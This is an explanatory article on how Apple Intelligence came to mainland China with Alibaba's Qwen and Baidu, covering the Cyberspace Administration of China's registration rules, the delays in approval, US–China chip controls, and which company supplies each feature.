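# The Apple–Alibaba Qwen deal and US–China rivalry in artificial intelligence

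## Background: Apple Intelligence, Qwen and the US–China contest in AI

The Apple–Alibaba deal is a partnership to bring Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset, to users in mainland China. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, supplies its AI model Qwen for use in Siri and two other tools. On 15 July 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), added Apple's service to the public list that generative AI services must join before launch, and Alibaba told reporters that Qwen would be part of it. There was still no launch date, MacRumors noted in *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). Developers got their first test version on 4 November, TechNode reported in *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). As of 2 December,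 the public release was due that month with the iPhone software update iOS 27.3, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

The December release includes only some of the AI features Apple offers elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, lists text rewriting, live translation, photo clean-up, custom emoji and summaries of mail and notifications, all of which run on Apple's own models. The release does not include Siri AI, the more capable assistant that Apple announced in June 2026. Qwen is an addition to Apple's features that users can leave switched off, according to *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), a report on Alibaba's announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

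### Apple Intelligence outside China

Apple first released Apple Intelligence in October 2024. Outside China, a request can go to a model on the device, to a server in a protected system that Apple designed, or, if the user wants, to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The current models date from June 2026. Apple describes a family of five, built with Google, two of which run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion, which is a lot for a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps. When a prompt arrives, a small part of the model selects the groups of parameters that suit the task, and the phone copies them into working memory, which also holds a core that is always active. Only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at any one time. The model makes this selection once per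 prompt, with occasional updates, because flash storage is too slow to swap parameters at every word.

Heavier requests go to Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple introduced in 2024. Apple designed it so that no one except the user, not even Apple, can access the personal data in a request. To let outsiders check this, the company published the source code of key components and a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run the server software. Three of the five models run on the system: a general-purpose model, one for making and editing images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which is for complex reasoning and tasks that require using other software. The first two run on Apple's own chips. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, the first time Apple has extended the system to another company's data centres. Nvidia says these are Blackwell-generation chips,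 with hardware that protects data during processing.

Google supplies Apple with model technology as well as rented machines. In a joint statement of 12 January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models would build on Gemini, Google's own model family. They did not disclose the price. Bloomberg put it at about $1 billion a year, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary of the press coverage by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Apple's own tests show a large improvement in the new generation. Its in-house graders preferred the new general-purpose server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the predecessor on 8.7 percent. These tests compare Apple's models only with its earlier ones, not with competitors' models.

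ChatGPT is separate from all this, an extension that users turn on in the settings, with or without an OpenAI account. It can then answer questions that Siri passes on, draft text in Writing Tools, and answer questions about what the camera sees through Visual Intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, the phone sends the request, any attachments the user chooses to share, and limited information needed to process it. Users of Siri AI have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly before anything goes to OpenAI. Others can turn off the confirmation step for text, but they must still confirm before the phone sends a photo or file. Qwen will appear in the same three features on Chinese iPhones, so Alibaba's role in China looks more like OpenAI's role elsewhere than like Google's.

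Apple has given no date for releasing any of the 2026 additions in China. In its announcement, *WWDC26* (2026), Apple wrote that Siri AI and the other new features would not be available there "while Apple works through regulatory requirements". On its support pages, Apple promises owners of compatible devices in mainland China "a core set" of features and repeats that the new ones will be delayed.

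### Alibaba, Qwen and the missing American chatbots

Alibaba Group, based in Hangzhou, runs the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. It also owns Alibaba Cloud and the *South China Morning Post*, the Hong Kong newspaper that carried some of the first reports on the July registration. Alibaba uses the name Qwen for both its family of AI models and a consumer chatbot.

Alibaba has released much of the Qwen family as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. By July 2025 it had done so for models of all sizes and for all kinds of input, according to Alibaba Cloud vice-president Ye Jieping, cited in *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) in the state-owned China Daily. The company also looks for customers abroad. In May 2026 it held its first international Qwen conference, in Singapore, where it presented new models and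 software agents and promised AI training for more than 1,000 local small businesses and students, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026).

In June 2025 Alibaba released an open version of Qwen3, then its main model, for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on Apple chips. AppleInsider took this as a sign that Apple Intelligence would soon launch in China. The release was weak evidence because any developer can use MLX, and the launch was still a year and a half away.

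Qwen has developed in a market without its main American rivals. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all unavailable in mainland China, though not all for the same reason. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. Its *ChatGPT Supported Countries* page omits both without giving a reason, and the company warns that it may block accounts used from places not on the list.

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, cites legal, regulatory and security risks to explain its ban on sales to China and other unsupported regions. It argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also fears distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs to gain some of its abilities. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than half owned by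 firms from an unsupported region, wherever that company operates.

Google does not officially offer Gemini in mainland China, and China's network filters broadly block Google's services anyway, according to Voidly, which tracks internet censorship. But Google announced in March 2026 that it would open Gemini to all users in Hong Kong, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

Free Malaysia Today noted in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) that the absence of these products helped Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Baidu build their own businesses. Their absence also narrowed Apple's options, because Apple offers the ChatGPT extension only where OpenAI offers ChatGPT. Looser regulation in Beijing would not have been enough to bring the extension to Chinese iPhones.

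### The search for a Chinese partner

Much of the press coverage of early 2025 treated a Chinese partner as a legal requirement. PYMNTS's *Apple Reportedly Links With Alibaba for Chinese AI Rollout* reported that the government required Apple to work with local developers on every AI model in devices sold in China. Apple World Today relayed a milder version, in which regulators had warned foreign companies of a "difficult and long process" unless they teamed up with a local firm. That version left open a slower route without a local partner. Apple eventually prepared its own model for China, with Alibaba's help.

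Most of what is known about the search comes from The Information, a technology news site. Its reports relied on unnamed sources, and other outlets summarised them. Apple began testing Chinese models in 2023 and chose Baidu, the search-engine company, as its main partner. Firstpost's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring its AI services* (2025) says that Baidu's models struggled to give satisfactory answers and that Apple refused to give Baidu more access to user data to improve them. PYMNTS mentions only the quality problem. The dispute over data is plausible, because Apple has invested heavily in keeping user data even from itself, but neither company has confirmed it in these accounts.

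Apple then considered models from Alibaba, Tencent (which owns the messaging app WeChat), ByteDance (which owns TikTok) and DeepSeek, a young company whose cheaply trained model had just attracted wide attention. Apple turned DeepSeek down because the company lacked the staff and experience to support a customer of Apple's size, PYMNTS reported. Tencent and ByteDance did not meet Apple's standards, according to Firstpost, which does not explain what those were.

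Firstpost attributes Apple's choice of Alibaba to Alibaba's shopping data, which could make the AI features more personal. But Apple reportedly refused to give Baidu more user data, so it would be odd for it to choose Alibaba for its skill in using such data. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, did not give this explanation when he announced the partnership at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2025. He said Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China*. By then the two companies had submitted their features to the regulator.

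Baidu remained involved, though reports in February 2025 gave it a smaller role than Alibaba. On the day of the July 2026 registration, a Baidu representative told the *South China Morning Post* that the company was working with Apple on AI features for China, according to a report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026).

The registration came seventeen months after Tsai's announcement, and part of the delay seems to have been political. The US–China trade dispute held up the launch in June 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025), and a truce later that year revived hopes of approval.

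### The contest in late 2026

The trade dispute is part of a wider contest in which the US and Chinese governments treat AI as a matter of national power. Alibaba is involved too, since US officials accuse it of helping China's military, which the company denies.

On public measures, the best Chinese models are now only months behind the best American ones. Washington tries to stay ahead mainly by restricting China's supply of chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in the following years, but the government then partly reversed the policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 the department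 began to review such sales case by case. Some American AI companies want a stricter policy, and Anthropic called for strong export controls in its statement on Chinese-owned customers.

Trump's offer did not cover Blackwell, the generation of chips on which Apple runs its new models in Google's cloud. The top tier of Apple Intelligence depends on those chips and on Google, whose services China filters, so Apple would have had trouble copying the tier into a Chinese data centre even with the CAC's approval.

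Beijing also imposes its own limits, both on chatbots and search engines and on hardware that Washington is willing to sell. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use only Chinese AI chips. Both measures were meant to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, even at some loss of performance.

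## How China registered Apple's AI service in July 2026

Before Apple could launch its AI features in China, it needed clearance from the CAC and from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks. The CAC's clearance came first. Its powers over generative AI come from rules that took effect in 2023.

### What the Interim Measures require

The rules are the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with six other government bodies, including the industry and police ministries. The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. Apple's trials of Chinese models from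 2023 onwards would have fallen under that exemption.

The registration duty is in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define either phrase, but regulators evidently read them broadly, since 988 generative AI services had completed registration by 30 June 2026. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, described the assessment and the filing as the core regulatory requirements for products of this kind.

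The filing duty began before the Interim Measures, in March 2022, with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed. Rules on synthetic text, voices and images followed in January 2023. The 2023 rules apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer the service, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). Alibaba therefore has its own filing duties as Apple's supplier.

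Even after registration, a provider must keep meeting the rules. Under Article 4, its service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the national image, promotes separatism or terrorism, or spreads false and harmful information. The provider has the legal responsibility of a content producer. If it finds illegal output, it must stop it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can also require it to explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works. For violations, the authorities can issue warnings, order the provider to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

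Developers have to rely on technical guidance for the security assessment. In February 2024, a year before Apple and Alibaba submitted their features, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a document listing 31 kinds of risk and asking developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer, so a developer could not pass by blocking every sensitive topic. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

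### Models on the phone and models from other companies

The Interim Measures cover any service that generates content for the Chinese public, whether its model runs in a data centre or on a phone. In practice the two are harder to treat alike, because the operator of a server can change a filter for every user at once, whereas a model on a phone changes only when the phone downloads an update. The CAC published its registrations of phone services in a separate notice in July 2026. According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), this was the first time the CAC had cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

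An app or feature that directly calls a model already registered by another company, such as an app that simply passes its users' questions to Qwen, needs no national registration. The CAC's local offices record it instead. They had recorded 598 such apps and features by the end of June 2026, according to figures the Securities Times published in connection with *“Apple智能”等7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务获备案*.

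Apple went through the full registration, most likely because its service includes its own models, which the phone downloads and runs. If Apple had only wanted to connect Siri to Qwen, as it connects Siri to ChatGPT elsewhere, local recording might have been enough.

### Whether the rules bar foreign models

As late as October 2026, ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a reprint of a MacRumors article, reported that Apple "had to partner" with Alibaba and Baidu because China restricts foreign AI technology.

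No article of the Interim Measures contains such a ban. Article 7 requires base models and training data to have lawful sources, and does not mention nationality. Article 23 requires foreign-invested AI services to comply with the law on foreign investment. Under Article 20, if a service provided to China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC is to have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Article 6 encourages home-grown algorithms, chips and software, but also international cooperation "on an equal and mutually beneficial basis".

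The standards committee came closer to a ban in its 2024 document, which told providers that build on another company's base model to use one that the authorities had already registered. This excluded all unregistered models, including Chinese ones, and so excluded GPT and Gemini as long as nobody had registered them. China's financial regulator took the same approach in June 2026, when it told banks and insurers that any generative model they bring in from outside must have CAC registration.

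A foreign model's prospects therefore depend on how the CAC grants registration, and the official line has favoured Chinese models. MacTech's *Apple has officially partnered with Alibaba to bring Apple Intelligence features* (2025) relays remarks by a senior CAC official that the *Financial Times* reported in late 2024. The official said foreign device makers could expect a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used Chinese models that the regulator had already approved, but a "difficult and long process" without local partners. These were one official's remarks, not a published policy. The Interim Measures set no deadline for registration, so a company that took the slower route could not hold the CAC to one.

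The disclosure requirements may deter foreign developers as much as any preference for local firms does. To register a service built on GPT or Gemini, Apple would have needed help from OpenAI or Google to answer inspectors' questions about that company's training data. It would also have needed the company's help to get a model trained for other markets through China's content tests.

Enforcement also works through registration. Article 17 does not state that a provider must register before launch, but the authorities treat registration as a condition of offering a service. In July 2023 a leading app-store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told developers that they lacked a licence and did not object to the model's origin, according to the message Xie and Zhao quote. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign whose targets included unregistered AI products. By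 early July it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and software agents for various violations, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. As part of the same effort, Huawei added a registration check to its app store.

### The unapproved appearance in March 2026

Apple's AI features reached some Chinese iPhones before the CAC had registered them. On 31 March 2026, mainland users noticed a new settings item called "Apple Intelligence and Siri", which soon disappeared. Apple blamed a software glitch, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026).

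Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026), which draws on the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman, gives the fullest description. The features were available for about an hour, though users who had activated them could keep using them. They required an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, iOS 26.4 or later and a Chinese Apple account, and the phone then downloaded about 9.5 gigabytes of models. Users got live translation, writing tools, image generation, Visual Intelligence and a tool for removing objects from photos. Wallstreetcn must be mistaken in dating all this to July, on the day of the CAC's notice. Other reports date it to March, which fits Gurman's remark that the first test version of iOS 26.5 came out the same day.

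The episode is evidence that Apple had a nearly complete Chinese version by the spring of 2026. Apple still had to replace at least one component, because some of the image recognition relied on Google's reverse image search, which does not work normally in mainland China. Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) therefore overstated Apple's progress when it took the episode as a sign that the technology was ready and that only compliance remained.

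Apple had also offered the Chinese public an unregistered AI service, though for only an hour. The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* judged that this exposed Apple to regulatory risk. The CAC registered the service fourteen weeks later, so any displeasure did not delay the application for long.

### The notice of 15 July

The CAC published its decision on its website and WeChat account on 15 July 2026. The notice is titled 《关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告》, roughly "Announcement of registration information for seven on-device generative AI services for mobile phones". Its text, which the Securities Times reprinted, is a single sentence. The CAC states that it and other departments have been registering generative AI services under the Interim Measures and that it is now publishing the details of seven new ones, but it gives no reasons or conditions.

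An attached table names the services, which Merits & Tree lists as Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi, OPPO's AndesGPT, vivo's on-device BlueLM, Xiaomi's HyperAI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and, from Nubia, a ByteDance Doubao model for phones. Some reports name ZTE, the telecoms manufacturer behind the Nubia brand, as the seventh company.

Apple's entry is in the name of a subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), with the registration number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. ("Zhineng" is Chinese for "intelligence".) Wallstreetcn reports that the registration dates from 8 July, a week before the notice. Both Wallstreetcn and ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* describe it as a registration for iPhones. In its statement of the same day, Alibaba also promised Qwen on iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro. It is unclear whether those devices need separate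 entries.

With the registration, Apple had met the Interim Measures' main condition for offering the service to the public. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) called this the removal of "a key regulatory hurdle", but other hurdles remained. Sina's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) noted that afternoon that the launch date, first features, compatible devices and software version were all still open.

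The registered company is foreign-owned, and its service includes models that Apple built. This suggests that foreign firms are not limited to offering Chinese companies' models. But Apple had Alibaba as a partner, so its case does not show how a foreign firm would fare without a Chinese one.

### The October permits and later updates

On 14 October, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the industry ministry had recently granted Apple network access permits. A phone needs such a permit before it can be sold in China for use on public networks. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the new permits allowed Apple to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang, to the iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones. Article 23 of the Interim Measures allows for this kind of second check, since providers must also obtain any other licence required by law.

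*Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (2026) noted that the iPhone Duo was due to go on sale in China the following week, but Apple did not launch the features with the phone. Bloomberg reported on the same day that the December release would leave out Image Playground, Apple's image-making app, and the newer version of its custom emoji, and would limit the tools for generating text. The permits covered models on particular phones. The published accounts do not explain whether the missing features await a further decision from regulators or more work by Apple.

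Apple also has to let the Chinese government approve updates to the AI models, ChinaTechNews.com reports. The published rules require only notification. Article 17 requires providers to file changes to a registered algorithm under the 2022 rules, which allow ten working days after the change to do so. The report is still plausible, because first registration is also stricter in practice than the rules require. Nobody has published whether approval is needed for every correction or only for each new generation of model. Apple revises its models often, so if even small updates need approval, iPhones in China will tend to run older models than iPhones elsewhere.

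### Why approval took so long

The launch slipped repeatedly during the seventeen months that Apple and Alibaba waited for registration. When Apple released the first test version of iOS 18.6 on 16 June 2025, iDownloadBlog expected the update to bring Apple Intelligence features to China (*Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China*, 2025), but it did not.

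The delay in approval has two proposed explanations. One is that the CAC's ordinary procedure was slow. The Next Web attributes a delay of more than a year to content filtering requirements and the security evaluation. The other is that Beijing withheld approval as leverage in its trade dispute with Washington. Press reports in June 2025 linked the delay to that dispute.

The July list supports the first explanation. The CAC registered Apple's service in the same batch as those of Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies, and no company had registered a service of this type before. The list also included Samsung, a South Korean company with no part in the tariff dispute between the United States and China. The CAC seems to have taken time to decide how to handle on-device models in general and then cleared the whole group together.

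One weakness in this argument is that the phone assistants of Huawei, vivo and OPPO were already in use before July, according to Sina, presumably under earlier registrations of the models behind them. Waiting for the new list did these companies little harm, while Apple had no AI features in China. The delay was formally equal but therefore mostly hurt Apple, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended that.

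The first eight digits of Apple's registration number, 20250616, look like a date, 16 June 2025. If the authorities accepted the application that day, the formal review took almost thirteen months, and the months before it went on preparation or preliminary checks. Thirteen months is a long time for an agency that registered 120 other services in May and June 2026 alone. But a June 2025 start would also complicate the leverage theory, because the formal process would have begun in the same month that the trade dispute was supposedly blocking it. The authorities could still have delayed the application for political reasons afterwards.

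In 2024 the CAC official advised companies to find a Chinese partner and promised easy approval to those that used approved Chinese models. Apple found a partner, but the process was still neither simple nor straightforward. This could suggest political interference, but Apple was also bringing its own models, for which the official's remarks implied a long review. The remaining dependence on Google's image search in March 2026 suggests that there were delays on Apple's side as well.

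The evidence that Beijing deliberately used the application as leverage is thinner. It consists mainly of the timing and unnamed sources, and no Chinese official has publicly connected the application to tariffs. The Interim Measures set no deadline and do not require the CAC to publish reasons, so it could leave an application unanswered without formally refusing it, and an outsider could not tell such a delay from a thorough review. But tariffs were probably not the only obstacle, because the CAC took at least another six months to register the service after the two governments reached a truce in late 2025. Disputes over chips continued in that period and may have played some part. The most likely explanation is that a new and slow procedure caused most of the delay, and that the trade dispute added to it in the middle of 2025.

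## What Apple's own model, Qwen and Baidu each do on Chinese iPhones

Apple announced its first AI features for mainland China on 31 October 2026, about two weeks after the new network permits became public. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, had told the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) on 15 October that Apple Intelligence had been approved and that a test version would follow later that month. The test version came slightly late, on 4 November. The Paper's *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Apple describes a service that runs on Apple's own generative models, with support for Qwen in some features.

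Apple had not released the finished software by 8 December. A third public test version came out at the start of the month, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026). Early on 8 December, Beijing time, Apple issued the release candidate, which becomes the final version unless testers find a serious fault. 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026) predicted a public release the following week.

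### Who supplies which feature

The fullest description of the design is in *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿). Apple's own models, adapted for the Chinese market, supply the basic features and run entirely on the phone. Qwen runs on servers and handles harder requests if the user agrees. Baidu supplies image search.

| Feature | What it does | Supplier |
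|---|---|---|
| Live Translation | Translates messages, phone and FaceTime calls and, with some AirPods, conversations in person | Apple |
| Writing Tools | Rewrites, proofreads and summarises existing text | Apple |
| Compose with Qwen | Writes new text or makes images from a prompt, inside Writing Tools | Alibaba |
| Photos | Removes unwanted objects, finds pictures from a description, makes short films from the user's photos | Apple |
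| Genmoji | Makes custom emoji from a description | Apple |
| Mail, notifications and notes | Summarises messages and transcripts, suggests replies, puts urgent items first | Apple |
| Siri | Takes spoken or typed requests and follows a conversation | Apple |
| Siri with Qwen | Answers broader questions, including questions about photos and documents | Alibaba |
| Visual Intelligence | Identifies objects and places through the camera | Alibaba and Baidu |

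Apple's photo-editing tool runs on the phone, so the picture never leaves the device. When a user removes a passer-by from a picture, one small model identifies the person, a second finds the person's edges and a third fills in the background. Live Translation also runs on the phone. It can translate ordinary text messages from Android phones, so the other person does not need an iPhone.

The Chinese version seems to lack Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that handle heavier requests in other countries. 爱范儿 reports that all of Apple's own features in China run on the device. If so, a user whose request is too difficult for the phone's models has to send it to Qwen or do without.

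### What Apple left out

Chinese iPhones lack everything Apple presented in June 2026, and the largest omission is Siri AI. Siri in China gets a new look, with coloured light around the edge of the screen, and works better when a speaker hesitates or changes a request halfway through. But it cannot draw on the user's personal information, understand what is on the screen or carry out tasks across several apps, as Siri AI is meant to do. Some Chinese competitors already offer assistants of this kind. *牵手阿里，苹果智能即将登陆中国市场！迟到两年多，能否借AI撬动换机需求？* (王, 2026) describes one from the phone maker Honor that can carry out tasks of more than a hundred steps.

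The separate Siri app is also missing, according to MacRumors, as cited in 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). The limit on text generation, one of the gaps Bloomberg had predicted in October, fits the design Apple then announced, in which Apple's own Writing Tools rework the user's text and only Qwen writes something new. The loss of Image Playground matters less because Compose with Qwen also makes images.

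Chinese users are broadly getting the older generation of Apple Intelligence. Apple's support pages list the 2026 additions separately from features that already worked with the previous year's software. The older group includes a version of Writing Tools for "users without Siri AI writing support", which is presumably the version on Chinese phones.

### How a request reaches Qwen

Qwen can answer questions about a user's documents, such as when a landlord must return the deposit under a rental contract saved as a PDF. The user first has to turn Qwen on and log in, either with a Qwen account or through Apple. 凤凰网 reported on the day of the announcement that Qwen does not work without a login, whereas ChatGPT elsewhere does.

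The user then selects the document and asks Siri the question. If Siri determines that the request needs Qwen, it offers to pass it on. The phone asks for permission before it sends a question, document or image, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). If the user agrees, the question and the PDF go to a server, where a Qwen model processes the contract and writes an answer. The answer appears in the same window, so the user doesn't need to open Alibaba's app. If the user refuses, the contract stays on the phone.

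A request without a document works the same way. 爱范儿 gives the example of asking Siri for a three-day travel plan for Kunming, in south-western China. It is unclear whether Chinese users will be able to turn off the confirmation step for text, as ChatGPT users can.

The feature uses different Qwen models for different tasks, and the companies plan to keep updating them. These models can be far larger than any that fit on a phone. Alibaba's most capable model in August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the larger of Apple's on-device models outside China. Apple has not named the Qwen models it uses, so Qwen3.8-Max may not be among them.

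Users open "Compose with Qwen" from Writing Tools, which is available wherever there is a text cursor. They describe what they want, and Qwen produces a draft or a picture. In one example from 爱范儿, Qwen turns a personal introduction into a classical Chinese poem with five characters to a line. Apple's own tools would handle more ordinary tasks on the phone itself, such as making an email to a manager more formal.

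"Ask Qwen" is an option in Visual Intelligence. The user points the camera at a building or an object and selects the option to identify it or learn more. The phone then has to send an image as well as a question, and Apple has promised to ask permission before sending either.

### Baidu's smaller part

In the announced product, Baidu provides image search within Visual Intelligence, replacing the Google search in the March 2026 version. Image search finds pictures that resemble what the camera shows, while Qwen generates a written answer about it.

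TechNode's *Baidu to power AI search for Apple's Apple Intelligence in China* (2026), published the day after the July registration, cited unnamed sources as saying that Baidu was developing an AI search service for Apple. The service would understand text and images and give Siri abilities suited to the Chinese market. Of these plans, only image search appears in accounts of the October announcement. Baidu may add the rest later, or Apple may have scaled back the plan.

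The iPhone Duo's network permit supports the narrower description of Baidu's role. Its latest version, dated 29 September, lists the registration numbers of three AI services, which 澎湃新闻 identifies as Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's image generator Tongyi Wanxiang. No Baidu service is listed, though a Baidu chatbot model inside Siri would probably need to be, while an ordinary image search would not. Tongyi Wanxiang most likely makes the pictures for Compose with Qwen, but Apple has not confirmed this.

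### Which devices and accounts qualify

The features work on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo, but not on the standard iPhone 15 or any older phone. Users must set both the phone and Siri to English or simplified Chinese. The Chinese version covers devices bought in mainland China and iPhones that meet Apple's conditions on region and Apple account. It keeps working when an eligible user travels abroad, 爱范儿 reports.

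Apple's announcement covered only iPhones, but the company promised to support other devices after the necessary approvals. The iPad and the Mac needed a further registration, which the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced on 9 November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026).

A week later Apple extended the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence to iPads and Macs in its test software. The eligible models are Macs and iPads with Apple's M-series chips, and iPad minis with the A17 Pro or A20 Pro chip, according to 金融界's *苹果推送27.3版iPadOS与macOS测试版，Apple智能国行版扩展至国行iPad与Mac* (2026), an automated news summary. The November registration was for tablets and laptops, so the Vision Pro may still need its own.

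### The Mac guide that Apple deleted

Apple had disclosed much of the Qwen design three months earlier, apparently by accident. On 8 August 2026 Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that Apple's support site had a Chinese-language guide to connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on a Mac. Users would have to turn on the extension and sign in to a Qwen account. Siri could then use Qwen for more detailed answers, including about photos and documents, and Writing Tools could use it to create text or images. This matches the October announcement, except that users can now also sign in through Apple.

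Apple removed the guide less than a day after publishing it and gave no explanation. There had been no equivalent for the iPhone or iPad, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). A plausible reason for the removal is that the Mac had no registration. The guide required macOS 26.6 or later, but Apple Intelligence reached Chinese Macs only in November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. Apple may have prepared the page for an earlier launch, or someone may have published it too soon.

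The guide is useful evidence because Apple wrote it as instructions for customers. By August, Apple evidently planned to offer Qwen as an extension that each user would choose to turn on.

### The report that Apple trained its own model for China

Six days after the guide appeared, Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China. The report, carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, cited three unnamed people, who said Apple had developed the model in partnership with Alibaba and trained it with Alibaba's support. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

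Reuters presented this as a change of strategy, because Apple had until then leaned towards using its Chinese partners' models. Another sign of a separate Chinese version was code in a test release of iOS 27 that pointed to a setup specific to mainland China, according to TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026). But the code could have been for connecting to Qwen, so it did not show that Apple had trained a new model.

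Apple has since confirmed part of the report, saying in its October announcement that it built the models behind Apple Intelligence. The service also has its own entry on the iPhone Duo's permit, separate from Qwen's. Neither company has publicly confirmed that Apple trained a model for China alone, or that Alibaba helped train it. Some further support comes from 爱范儿, whose sister publication APPSO had heard that the partnership included joint training as well as the use of Qwen in Apple's features. APPSO did not identify its sources either, and they could be the same people who spoke to Reuters.

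Reuters also reported that Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary AI model in China. But the CAC registered Samsung's Galaxy AI service in the same notice as Apple's, so Apple is the first only if Samsung's Chinese service depends on models from other companies.

"Support" could mean that Alibaba supplied computing power or Chinese training text, or helped Apple prepare for the CAC's content tests. Alibaba's role would be larger if Apple had started from one of Qwen's open-weight models or trained its own model on Qwen's answers, because the model that Apple calls its own would then get some of its abilities from Qwen. Apple's statement that it built the models does not rule out either possibility, since its newest models outside China also carry Apple's name and build on Google's Gemini.

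### Whether Qwen is the backbone or an optional extra

Press accounts disagree about how much of the Chinese service depends on Alibaba. In July, TechNode wrote that Qwen would provide the "underlying AI capabilities". A month later, The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* argued that Apple had "handed the brain to Alibaba", with Baidu in charge of search. This view goes back to February 2025, when Joe Tsai said in Dubai that Alibaba's AI would power Apple's phones in China.

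Other reports compare Qwen to the optional use of ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere. MacRumors did so in August in *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba*. In November, Hüber wrote in *Qwen-Chatbot*, on the German site ComputerBase, that the arrangement resembled the 2024 ChatGPT integration, and noted that Apple had still not explained the role of its own Chinese model.

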